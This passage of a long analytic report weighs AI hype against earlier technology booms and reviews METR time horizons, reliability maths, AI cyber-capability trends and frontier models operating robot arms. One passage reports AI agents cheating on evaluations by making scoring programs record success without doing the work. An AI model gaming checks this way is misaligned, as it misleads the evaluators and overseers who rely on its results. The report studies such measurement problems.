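Linden and Fenn were confident that most technologies follow the curve, because people stay the same even when the technology changes, but they allowed for many exceptions. Text messaging became popular without much of a peak or a trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including AI, go through the cycle repeatedly. "Ghost" technologies work but don't attract enough users. In 2003 these included video on demand, which hundreds of millions of people now pay for. "Extinct" technologies lose to a competitor before they mature. With this many exceptions, almost any history fits the model, so the model is of very little use for forecasting.

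Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, tested Gartner's curve of peak, disappointment and recovery against Gartner's own technology databases. They found that the evidence did not consistently fit Gartner's reports. They thought hype was real and worth studying, but suggested that researchers look for it within older models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

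Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, reviewed about twenty years of Gartner's annual Hype Cycle charts. He wrote in an article on Predictive Analytics World that he had looked for such a review and found none. More than 200 technologies had appeared on the charts, more than fifty of them for only one year. Mullany found only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, that Gartner had spotted early and that had then gone through the stages roughly as predicted. The technology writer David Gerard quotes Mullany's conclusion that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" and adds the example of the smartphone, which Gartner placed on the recovery slope in 2006 without ever having shown it at a peak.

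The Economist estimated in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024) that only about a fifth of technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall out of favour never recover.

Some academic studies have found hype cycles. Shi and Herniman report that Floortje Alkemade and Roald Suurs examined several thousand public statements of expectation about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, and saw signs of the pattern in all three technologies they followed. But a study of three technologies that a government was promoting can only confirm that hype occurs. To find out how often it occurs, researchers would need a sample that included technologies nobody hyped. Shi and Herniman also point out that users of the model measure different things, sometimes plotting expectations and sometimes visibility. A plane crash,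 for example, makes an airline more visible without raising anyone's expectations of it.

The curve probably seems more accurate than it is because people judge it by the technologies that survived. Suppose 100 technologies collapse after a period of hype and 40 recover, in line with The Economist's estimate. Twenty years later, people use all 40 every day but remember only 5 of the 60 failures. Of the 45 collapses they remember, 89% ended in recovery, although the true rate was 40%. Gerard, who writes about cryptocurrency, complains that promoters of failing products exploit this by presenting a crash as a stage on the way to success. Gartner itself now concedes that "some fall off along the way".

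The curve does not help sceptics either. Anyone who places AI at the peak is assuming that a collapse will follow, which is the point in dispute. It is more informative to examine particular booms, including who made which claims, what anyone measured, and what happened afterwards.

### Internet traffic and the telecoms boom

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published a paper stating that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by about 12.6 in a year. Others said it was doubling every three months, which would multiply it by 16. Telephone and cable companies were then borrowing heavily to lay optical fibre, and the claim implied that they could hardly lay too much. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, used it to persuade financial analysts that the supply of fibre in the United States could not possibly meet demand.

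*Internet growth*, by Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, showed that internet traffic could not have grown 16 times a year for six years. At the end of 1994, the last time good public figures existed, the main American internet network carried about 15 terabytes a month. Six years of such growth would have multiplied that by almost 17 million. Even with 500 million internet users, a generous estimate, each would have had to receive about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most had modems that could manage 28,000 bits per second at best, and used them for less than an hour a day.

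Traffic did double roughly every 100 days, as was famously claimed, but only during 1995 and 1996. From 1997 it roughly doubled each year. Over the four years from 1997 to 2000, the claimed rate would have multiplied traffic by about 25,000, whereas doubling every year multiplies it by 16.

Odlyzko also had detailed records from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic on its link from the United States grew by 88% a year, while the link's capacity grew by 165% a year. Over the whole period, traffic rose about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold, so the link was about a fifth as full at the end as at the beginning. One academic network isn't enough evidence to draw conclusions about the whole internet, but other networks showed similar growth.

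The claim came from UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by the telecoms company WorldCom. Odlyzko traced the Commerce Department's figure to a software company's white paper, which attributed it to Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist. In 2010, Odlyzko told network engineers that O'Dell and his colleagues had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network. Journalists and officials thought they meant all internet traffic. Capacity can grow much faster than traffic, and at the end of 2000 O'Dell himself gave annual growth figures of eightfold for capacity and twofold for traffic. Doubling times quoted for AI need the same check of what doubled. A doubling time of a few months, for example, has been reported for the length of task that models can complete.

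By then a government department, a former head of the telecoms regulator and Business Week had all repeated some version of the claim. Odlyzko could find no hard data behind any of these statements, though readers may have taken them as independent confirmation. According to CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, the true figures took five years to come out because network providers would not release them. Odlyzko had his own interest, since AT&T competed with WorldCom, but his argument is still persuasive because readers could check the arithmetic themselves.

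*The Great Telecom Implosion* (Starr, 2002) counted 23 telecoms bankruptcies by September 2002 and reported that an index of communications technology shares had fallen by 86%. A Brookings Institution policy brief estimated that shareholders had lost roughly $2 trillion and that half a million workers had lost their jobs. WorldCom, which had also falsified its accounts, went bankrupt in July 2002. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that telecoms companies' average return on capital in 2001 was minus 82.8%.

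Yet the network kept working, and the cables stayed in the ground when their bankrupt owners lost them. Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate in July 2002 that communications services "remain vital to consumers around the globe" (CNN/Money, 2002). In *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko accepted that there was far too much fibre and that using it up would take a long time, but traffic was still doubling each year. In *Internet economics, Internet evolution, and misleading networking myths*, Odlyzko (2005) expected strong growth to continue even after the "gross overinvestment". It did, and fibre funded partly by people who lost their savings in the crash later carried films to viewers, including some of those same people.

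Investors were right that the internet would matter but overestimated how fast it would grow. In *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges* (2010), Odlyzko blames gullibility, arguing that a "beautiful illusion" ensnares investors and the public. In this case, the illusion exaggerated real growth. Internet traffic was doubling every year, already faster than any other communications service, but the companies that went bankrupt had planned for a rate several times higher.

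### Driverless cars

The claims about driverless cars are closer to the question about frontier AI because they concerned a machine's ability to do a physical task. In December 2015 Elon Musk expected complete autonomy in about two years. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals working as a taxi by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, president of the taxi company Lyft, predicted that most of its rides would be in self-driving cars within five years. All three had something to sell, and Musk's company, Tesla, began charging customers in October 2016 for a "Full Self-Driving" option that did not yet exist.

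On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. They had also made it wait one second before braking hard, to avoid stopping for false alarms. The human operator, whose job was to take over, had been watching a television show on her phone.

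Thirteen months after the death, Toyota, its supplier Denso and the investment firm SoftBank still agreed to put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. But the technology was not ready, and in December 2020 Uber handed the unit to a start-up called Aurora, in which it invested $400 million as part of the deal.

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, got further. By October 2023, it was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco. That month, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of an early report to regulators, and California suspended its permits. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

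General Motors' decision was a poor guide to the state of the technology. That same autumn, Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009 and belongs to Google's parent company, was already giving about 150,000 paid driverless rides a week. In February 2026, when it raised another $16 billion, it reported more than 400,000 a week in six American metropolitan areas. The service is still small compared with Uber, whose drivers complete more than 40 million trips a day worldwide, about 700 times Waymo's rate.

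Waymo's published safety record covers 127 million miles without a driver up to September 2025. The company calculates that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, though they have published an earlier version in a peer-reviewed journal. The distance is still too short to compare death rates reliably. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary traffic would produce about 1.5 deaths in 127 million miles, with roughly a one in five chance of none.

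Driverless cars still make strange mistakes. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded at least 19 cases.

A Waymo car has access, because its software is connected to the steering and brakes, and it is competent on the roads where it operates. It isn't independent, because a passenger chooses each destination and the company chooses the city. It also isn't a frontier AI system as defined here, because Waymo built its software only to drive. Driverless cars are good evidence that software can control a heavy machine among people for millions of miles. But Google's engineers worked on driving for about eleven years before Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in 2020, and even then it covered only part of the Phoenix area. People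 who concluded from Musk's failed forecast that the cars would never work were also wrong.

### Nanotechnology, where danger did not sell

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He calculated that if each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine would become 68 billion after ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, though Drexler knew they would run out of raw material long before then. But he warned that machines able to live off the natural world might spread too fast for anyone to stop them, a danger that became known as "grey goo".

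The alarm reached a wide public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired. Joy feared nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. His proposal seems unlikely to have made him money, since Sun sold the powerful computers that such research needed.

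The people who stood to make money from nanotechnology distanced themselves from grey goo. President Clinton had announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative three months before Joy's article, and spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel and of detecting tumours only a few cells across. An official at the National Science Foundation forecast a market of $1 trillion a year by 2015. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who championed the initiative and had co-founded a company to sell carbon nanotubes, argued that Drexler's machines were impossible. He wrote that a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a chemical reaction, that there is no room for them at that scale, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that cells already build proteins with molecular machines. In a published exchange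 in 2003, Smalley complained that Drexler and those around him had "scared our children".

That year Congress authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of whether Drexler's kind of manufacturing was feasible. The final version replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", a branch of chemistry that already existed, and Drexler's supporters blamed industry lobbying for the change. Congress still acknowledged the danger by listing self-replicating machines among the subjects for a study of responsible development.

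Nobody has built Drexler's machines. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that scientists could not yet reliably predict how well such manufacturing might work, which left his dispute with Smalley unsettled. By then Drexler had argued that useful molecular factories would not need to copy themselves, and had said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". Other kinds of nanotechnology came into everyday use. Manufacturers put fine particles into sunscreen, and the Covid-19 vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna used tiny droplets of fat to carry their active ingredient into cells.

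This history counts against the idea that warning of danger always helps sell a technology. Nanotechnology's backers kept promoting Drexler's promise of building things atom by atom, but dropped his warning of catastrophe because they judged that it would lose them money and public support. If AI companies were following the same commercial instincts, we would expect them to do the same.

The comparison with nanotechnology has limits. A company that sells nanotubes gains nothing from stories about runaway machines, because its product doesn't resemble them. An AI company sells a general ability to get things done, so stories about its power may make the product more appealing. The nanotechnology case also doesn't support the AI warnings. Joy was almost certainly sincere, but the machines he feared still don't exist a quarter century later. Today's AI systems do exist, so people can test them,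 which nobody could do with an assembler.

### AI spending and the bubble warnings

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* in Tom's Hardware. Most of the increase is for AI. The telecoms industry spent $444 billion between 1996 and 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times.

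| | Telecoms, 1996–2001 | Four technology companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $444 billion in six years | about $725 billion in one year |
| Yearly average | $74 billion | $725 billion |
| Yearly average in 2026 prices | about $150 billion | $725 billion |
| Yearly average as a share of the US economy | about 0.8% | about 2.3% |

By this measure the AI boom is nearly three times as large as the telecoms boom. The comparison is rough because the 2026 figure includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres outside the United States, and leaves out other companies building for AI.

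Revenue has grown quickly too. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who said OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Together that is about $135 billion a year. If the equipment bought in 2026 lasts five years, it loses $145 billion in value a year. Electricity, staff and the equipment bought in 2025 and 2027 add to that cost. The four companies also use the equipment for advertising, search and other cloud services, but the spending still makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast.

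*Beyond the AI hype* (2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, makes the case against calling this a bubble. It argues that the leading AI companies, unlike many dot-com companies, already have large revenues, and that cloud providers report more demand than they can serve. It also quotes an OpenAI employee's claim that the price of using AI models fell by 99% in eighteen months. The report's revenue figures are now far too low, which strengthens its case. At the time of the report, OpenAI was worth about 46 times its yearly revenue. In September 2026, it was seeking money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters and Bloomberg, which would be about 20 times the revenue that Axios reported.

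But telecoms companies also had real revenues and customers. Crowe told analysts in 2000 that demand would outrun supply, and the error became obvious only to people who measured how much of the cables' capacity was in use. The equivalent for AI would be measuring how busy the chips are and what they are used for. Demand should last if customers are paying for work that saves them money, but it could disappear if many of them are start-ups spending investors' money and that funding stops. Falling prices are also ambiguous, because they bring in new customers but also ruined many owners of fibre.

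The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that shares of technology companies focused on AI looked overvalued and that the risk of a sharp fall had increased. That month Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), was somewhat reassured that companies were paying for the boom mostly with their own cash, so a crash would do less harm to banks. By December the Bank of England was more concerned, because it expected outside finance, mostly debt, to cover about half of the next five years' spending on AI infrastructure. Debt had turned the telecoms slump into a wave of bankruptcies. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that even a moderate fall in the value of AI shares could take 0.4 percentage points off global economic growth that year.

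### If the boom ends in a crash

Central banks are judging whether shares cost too much, not whether AI systems can do what their makers claim. A share price depends on future profit, and a technology can work well without making its owners rich. Competitors may sell the same thing for less, or customers may arrive five years after the loans fall due. This happened to the owners of fibre networks. If many companies learn to build capable AI systems, competition could lower prices and profits.

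A crash would still be some evidence about capability, since investors also lose money on things that don't work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crash has a probability of 0.5 if AI systems are as capable as their makers claim and 0.7 if they aren't. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.7, so a crash should lower a person's confidence in the claims from 50% to about 42%, while a continued boom should raise it to about 63%. A direct test could change that confidence much more. The market's fate should be even weaker evidence about physical control, because AI companies earn most of their money from office work and programming, and sales of a coding assistant are almost no evidence of whether the model behind it can operate a pump.

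A crash would probably slow the training of new models, which depends on new money, but it would do little to existing ones. Fibre lasts for decades and AI chips for perhaps five years, so a bankrupt AI company's equipment would stay useful for less time than a bankrupt telephone company's did. But developers have already released many capable models for anyone to download, and those copies would keep working whatever happened to the developers.

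## The pace and reliability of frontier AI

Tests are better evidence than share prices of what AI systems can do, and several organisations outside the AI companies now run such tests regularly. The results support the claim that the systems are improving fast. But even the best systems still fail often, which matters a great deal when they are connected to equipment such as a pump or a turbine.

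### How METR measures progress

The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and uses an average of the successful times as the task's length. Most of the tasks involve programming, machine learning or computer security. METR then gives the same task to an AI agent, usually six times, and records how often the agent succeeds. Agents tend to succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success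 from a task's length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. The people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day of a job, so a two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can replace an experienced employee for two hours.

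*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, gives these figures up to early 2026. METR added the last one in May.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
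| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though growth might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates are closer to four months. In a year, the horizon would grow about 3-fold if it doubled every seven months, 8-fold if every four months, and 17-fold if every 89 days.

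The latest horizons are also imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. To measure a horizon precisely, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and by 2026 it was running out of hard ones. In January it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). It had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Correcting a statistical mistake in March also cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable, so the figure for Mythos is at the limit of what it could reliably measure.

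The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Mythos's anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

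METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented evidence from the new tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Progress on some kinds of work was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models were weaker at work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

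METR also measured progress without using horizons. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about four months later, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The pilot used a single task and measured people working with AI, not AI alone.

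### Other measures of progress

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts the recent rise at 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam notes that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double roughly every 4.3 months, close to METR's own trend. A high score doesn't mean a model can do an employee's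 job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for staff, including the two at the top of the index.

Hacking skill could help an AI agent gain access to computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long a hacking task a model can complete alone, and in December 2025 it reported that this length was doubling about every eight months. By the time it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it had shortened that estimate to less than five months, and the newest models exceeded even that faster trend. These tasks are separate exercises, such as finding a flaw in one program, so they are easier than attacking a defended network from start to finish.

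METR, Epoch and the institute all find rapid progress using different methods. Their findings are not fully independent, because all three rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, and companies train their models on such tasks. Their agreement is therefore strong evidence of fast progress in programming, mathematics and hacking, but weaker evidence about other work.

### Why speed is not reliability

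A 50% horizon is the length of task at which an agent is as likely to fail as to succeed. Nobody would let such an agent run a boiler. To estimate what it could do more reliably, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. If it has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task, it has a 50% chance of getting through the first half of a 32-hour task and, if it does, a 50% chance of getting through the second. It therefore completes the whole task 25% of the time. For a task of length *t* and a 50% horizon of *h*, the formula is:

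**success rate = 2^(−t/h)**

In Ord's model, the longest task an agent can complete at a success rate *p* is *h* × log₂(1/*p*), where *h* is its 50% horizon. If *h* is 16 hours, the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. METR measured about 3.1 hours for Mythos, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours, both below the prediction. The table compares Ord's model with an S-shaped curve of METR's type that passes through 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%.

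| Success rate required | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 16 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolated, not measured. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. An evaluator would have to see an agent succeed about 3,000 times in a row to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

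There is also direct evidence that neither column is reliable for very short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. If so, splitting a half-hour job into two-minute pieces would do little to make each piece more reliable.

Ord's model probably predicts too long an 80% horizon because it treats failure as a random event that could happen in any minute of a task, whereas agents often fail because they lack a particular skill. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, roughly GPT-5's own horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such an agent may be highly reliable at one job and consistently fail at another that takes a person just as long.

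This limits how much retrying can improve reliability. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, three attempts would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. But suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third, and has a 50% chance per attempt on the rest. Its first attempt still succeeds 50% of the time, but three attempts raise the chance of at least one success only to 62.5%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%.

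Equipment that must not fail needs much higher reliability than any of these figures. An agent that adjusted a valve every ten minutes and was right 99.9% of the time would make a mistake about once a week. The international safety standard IEC 61508 sets grades for systems that protect people from dangerous machinery. Even its lowest grade for continuous operation requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years.

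Horizons measure the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent has been running, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't imply that an agent would wreck a pumping station within a day. Keeping a pump at a steady pressure is a short, easy task repeated many times, and METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Engineers can also add simple controls that reject any dangerous command from the agent, so the whole system can be more reliable than the agent alone.

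Unreliability is also less reassuring when the aim is to cause damage, because an attacker who wants to stop a turbine may need to succeed only once, while an operator has to keep it running every day. The figures are therefore good evidence that frontier AI systems are not ready to run critical equipment unsupervised, but weak evidence that they could not disrupt it.

### Objections to the measurements

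Gary Marcus objected to METR's 50% bar in *The latest AI scaling graph*, soon after the first chart appeared. He praised METR's careful task design, but thought METR had started from a flawed premise and that its publicity had dropped the technical report's caveats. He is right that succeeding half the time is a poor standard for useful work. The choice of bar matters less for the pace of progress, because METR finds that 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate to 50% horizons. If both double every four months, agents are improving quickly by either measure, even if their 80% horizons are still too short for the job.

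Agents can also cheat, for example by making a scoring program record a success without doing the work. In June 2026 METR gave three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider the figures robust. A hypothetical agent that succeeds honestly in four of ten attempts, cheats in three and fails in three has a success rate of 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the attempts with cheating are excluded. For physical equipment, cheating should count as failure, because a faked pressure reading leaves the actual pressure unchanged. METR's reviewers look for cheating and rescore the attempts they catch, so cheating alone is unlikely to explain the earlier trend.

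Other tests contain mistakes. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark of 500 problems. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct answers, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower models' scores, while familiar problems raise them, so the benchmark is now a poor measure of coding ability. This does not discredit METR's trend, because METR keeps most of its problems private.

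A deeper problem is that tasks a computer can grade differ from most real work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks seldom involve other people or a scarce resource, and that a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. METR acknowledges these differences and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The difference in consequences matters most for physical control, because a chemical spill can't be undone like a bad code edit.

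Naam has the best evidence of how large the gap is between benchmarks and real-world use. He compared the benchmarks with data that Google and OpenAI published about their own researchers' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and broken tools. The benchmarks projected tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also found that the length of task the models could handle at OpenAI had grown much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

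The same data show considerable progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. OpenAI collected these figures itself, and its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the tasks became harder, the figures understate the progress.

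OpenAI's data also show a weakness in the constant-failure-rate model. If agents succeed 46% of the time on tasks of two to four hours, the model predicts an 80% success rate at a task length of more than half an hour, but Naam's adjusted figure is 16 minutes. On real work, agents seem to fail at short tasks more often than their success at long ones would suggest. For jobs that demand high reliability, this is a greater concern than the length of the longest task they can complete.

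Consistency can be low even on questions with definite answers. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that its new model answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and every attempt independent, this would imply about 91% accuracy on a single attempt. A buyer who saw only the 91% might overlook how often the model gets a question wrong after previously getting it right.

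Performance on software tasks is an even poorer guide to performance on physical ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to driving and to operating a computer by looking at its screen. Horizons in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, partly because the models saw poorly, as METR (2026) noted in January. METR (2026) also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, though the model could at the time do software tasks that took a person far longer. These results are old for a fast-moving field, but they show why a 16-hour horizon in programming does not imply a 16-hour horizon in work with a robot. Software horizons may be less misleading for industrial equipment operated by typing commands and reading numbers, since an agent needs neither hands nor good eyesight for that.

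### Who pays the measurers

METR gets its money mainly from philanthropies. It accepts free computing credits from the large AI companies but no payments, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. It can buy access to public models like anyone else, but it needs the companies' permission to study unreleased models and internal data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, saying it might help competitors. Naam reports that the economists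 Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement while the evidence remains secret, so METR's conclusion about Anthropic deserves less weight than its public time horizons, which others have recalculated.

The British government funds the AI Security Institute, but companies decide whether to let it test models before release. OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark and received access to most of the problems. These ties don't mean that the measurements are wrong, but a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can refuse access next time, so an evaluator that depends on access has a reason to be tactful. Many people in this field also joined it because they fear advanced AI, which could bias them towards alarm.

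### When experts expect general AI

Forecasts for the arrival of general AI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, range from the next few years to the middle of the century. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of a widely read scenario called *AI 2027*, wrote in November 2026 that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", meaning a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the typical estimate in July for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, assuming that general AI arrives before 2100. The institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially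 underestimating progress. The forecasts differ partly because they define general AI differently. The institute's definition requires a system to outperform nearly all professionals in mainly non-physical occupations, while Metaculus's includes the ability to direct a robot to assemble a detailed model car.

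## Operating robots directly

Robots give a frontier AI system its most direct way to act on the physical world, but a system that can finish twelve hours' worth of programming may still fail to put the cap on a pen. Earlier tests on real robots covered only a few models or a few tasks. In the autumn of 2026, several groups ran larger tests, on real robots and in simulation, and found that general-purpose models can now operate robot arms without training for the particular task, though slowly and with many mistakes.

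### From camera image to movement

A robot works in a loop. Its cameras take pictures, a computer chooses a movement, the motors carry it out, and the cameras take new pictures. When a frontier model chooses the movement, it outputs numbers. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a set-up in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives each robot arm a target position in metres, an orientation, and a command to open or close the gripper. Other software calculates how far each joint must turn to put the gripper there, and a controller updates the arm 25 times a second.

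A model can also write a control program in advance. The program reads the cameras and moves the robot without calling the model again, so it reacts as fast as any other software. To write it, the model needs to know which commands the robot accepts, and the program needs a way to find objects in the camera images. The program fails when something happens that the model did not plan for, such as a ball rolling off to one side.

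If the model commands each movement itself, it can look at the result and change its plan. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this direct robot control. It needs cameras and an interface that accepts numbers, but no task-specific program or training. Its weaknesses are speed and precision. The model also does better when other software handles the joints. *Embo-Harness* (2026) found that models controlling the joints themselves succeeded only 20% of the time and were poor at judging how far an arm should move in a given time.

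A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is trained specifically to turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It is much faster than a frontier model, but it usually needs demonstrations, which people record by steering the robot through the task. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026) gave five VLAs 100 demonstrations of each task. One of them, π0.5, then completed 93.6% of its trials on a two-armed robot. VLAs can fail badly when the surroundings change. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder et al., 2026) trained π0.5 on 5,000 demonstrations totaling 366 hours, then tested it in simulated kitchens whose style it had not seen. It succeeded in 2% of its attempts at one task and none at the other nine.

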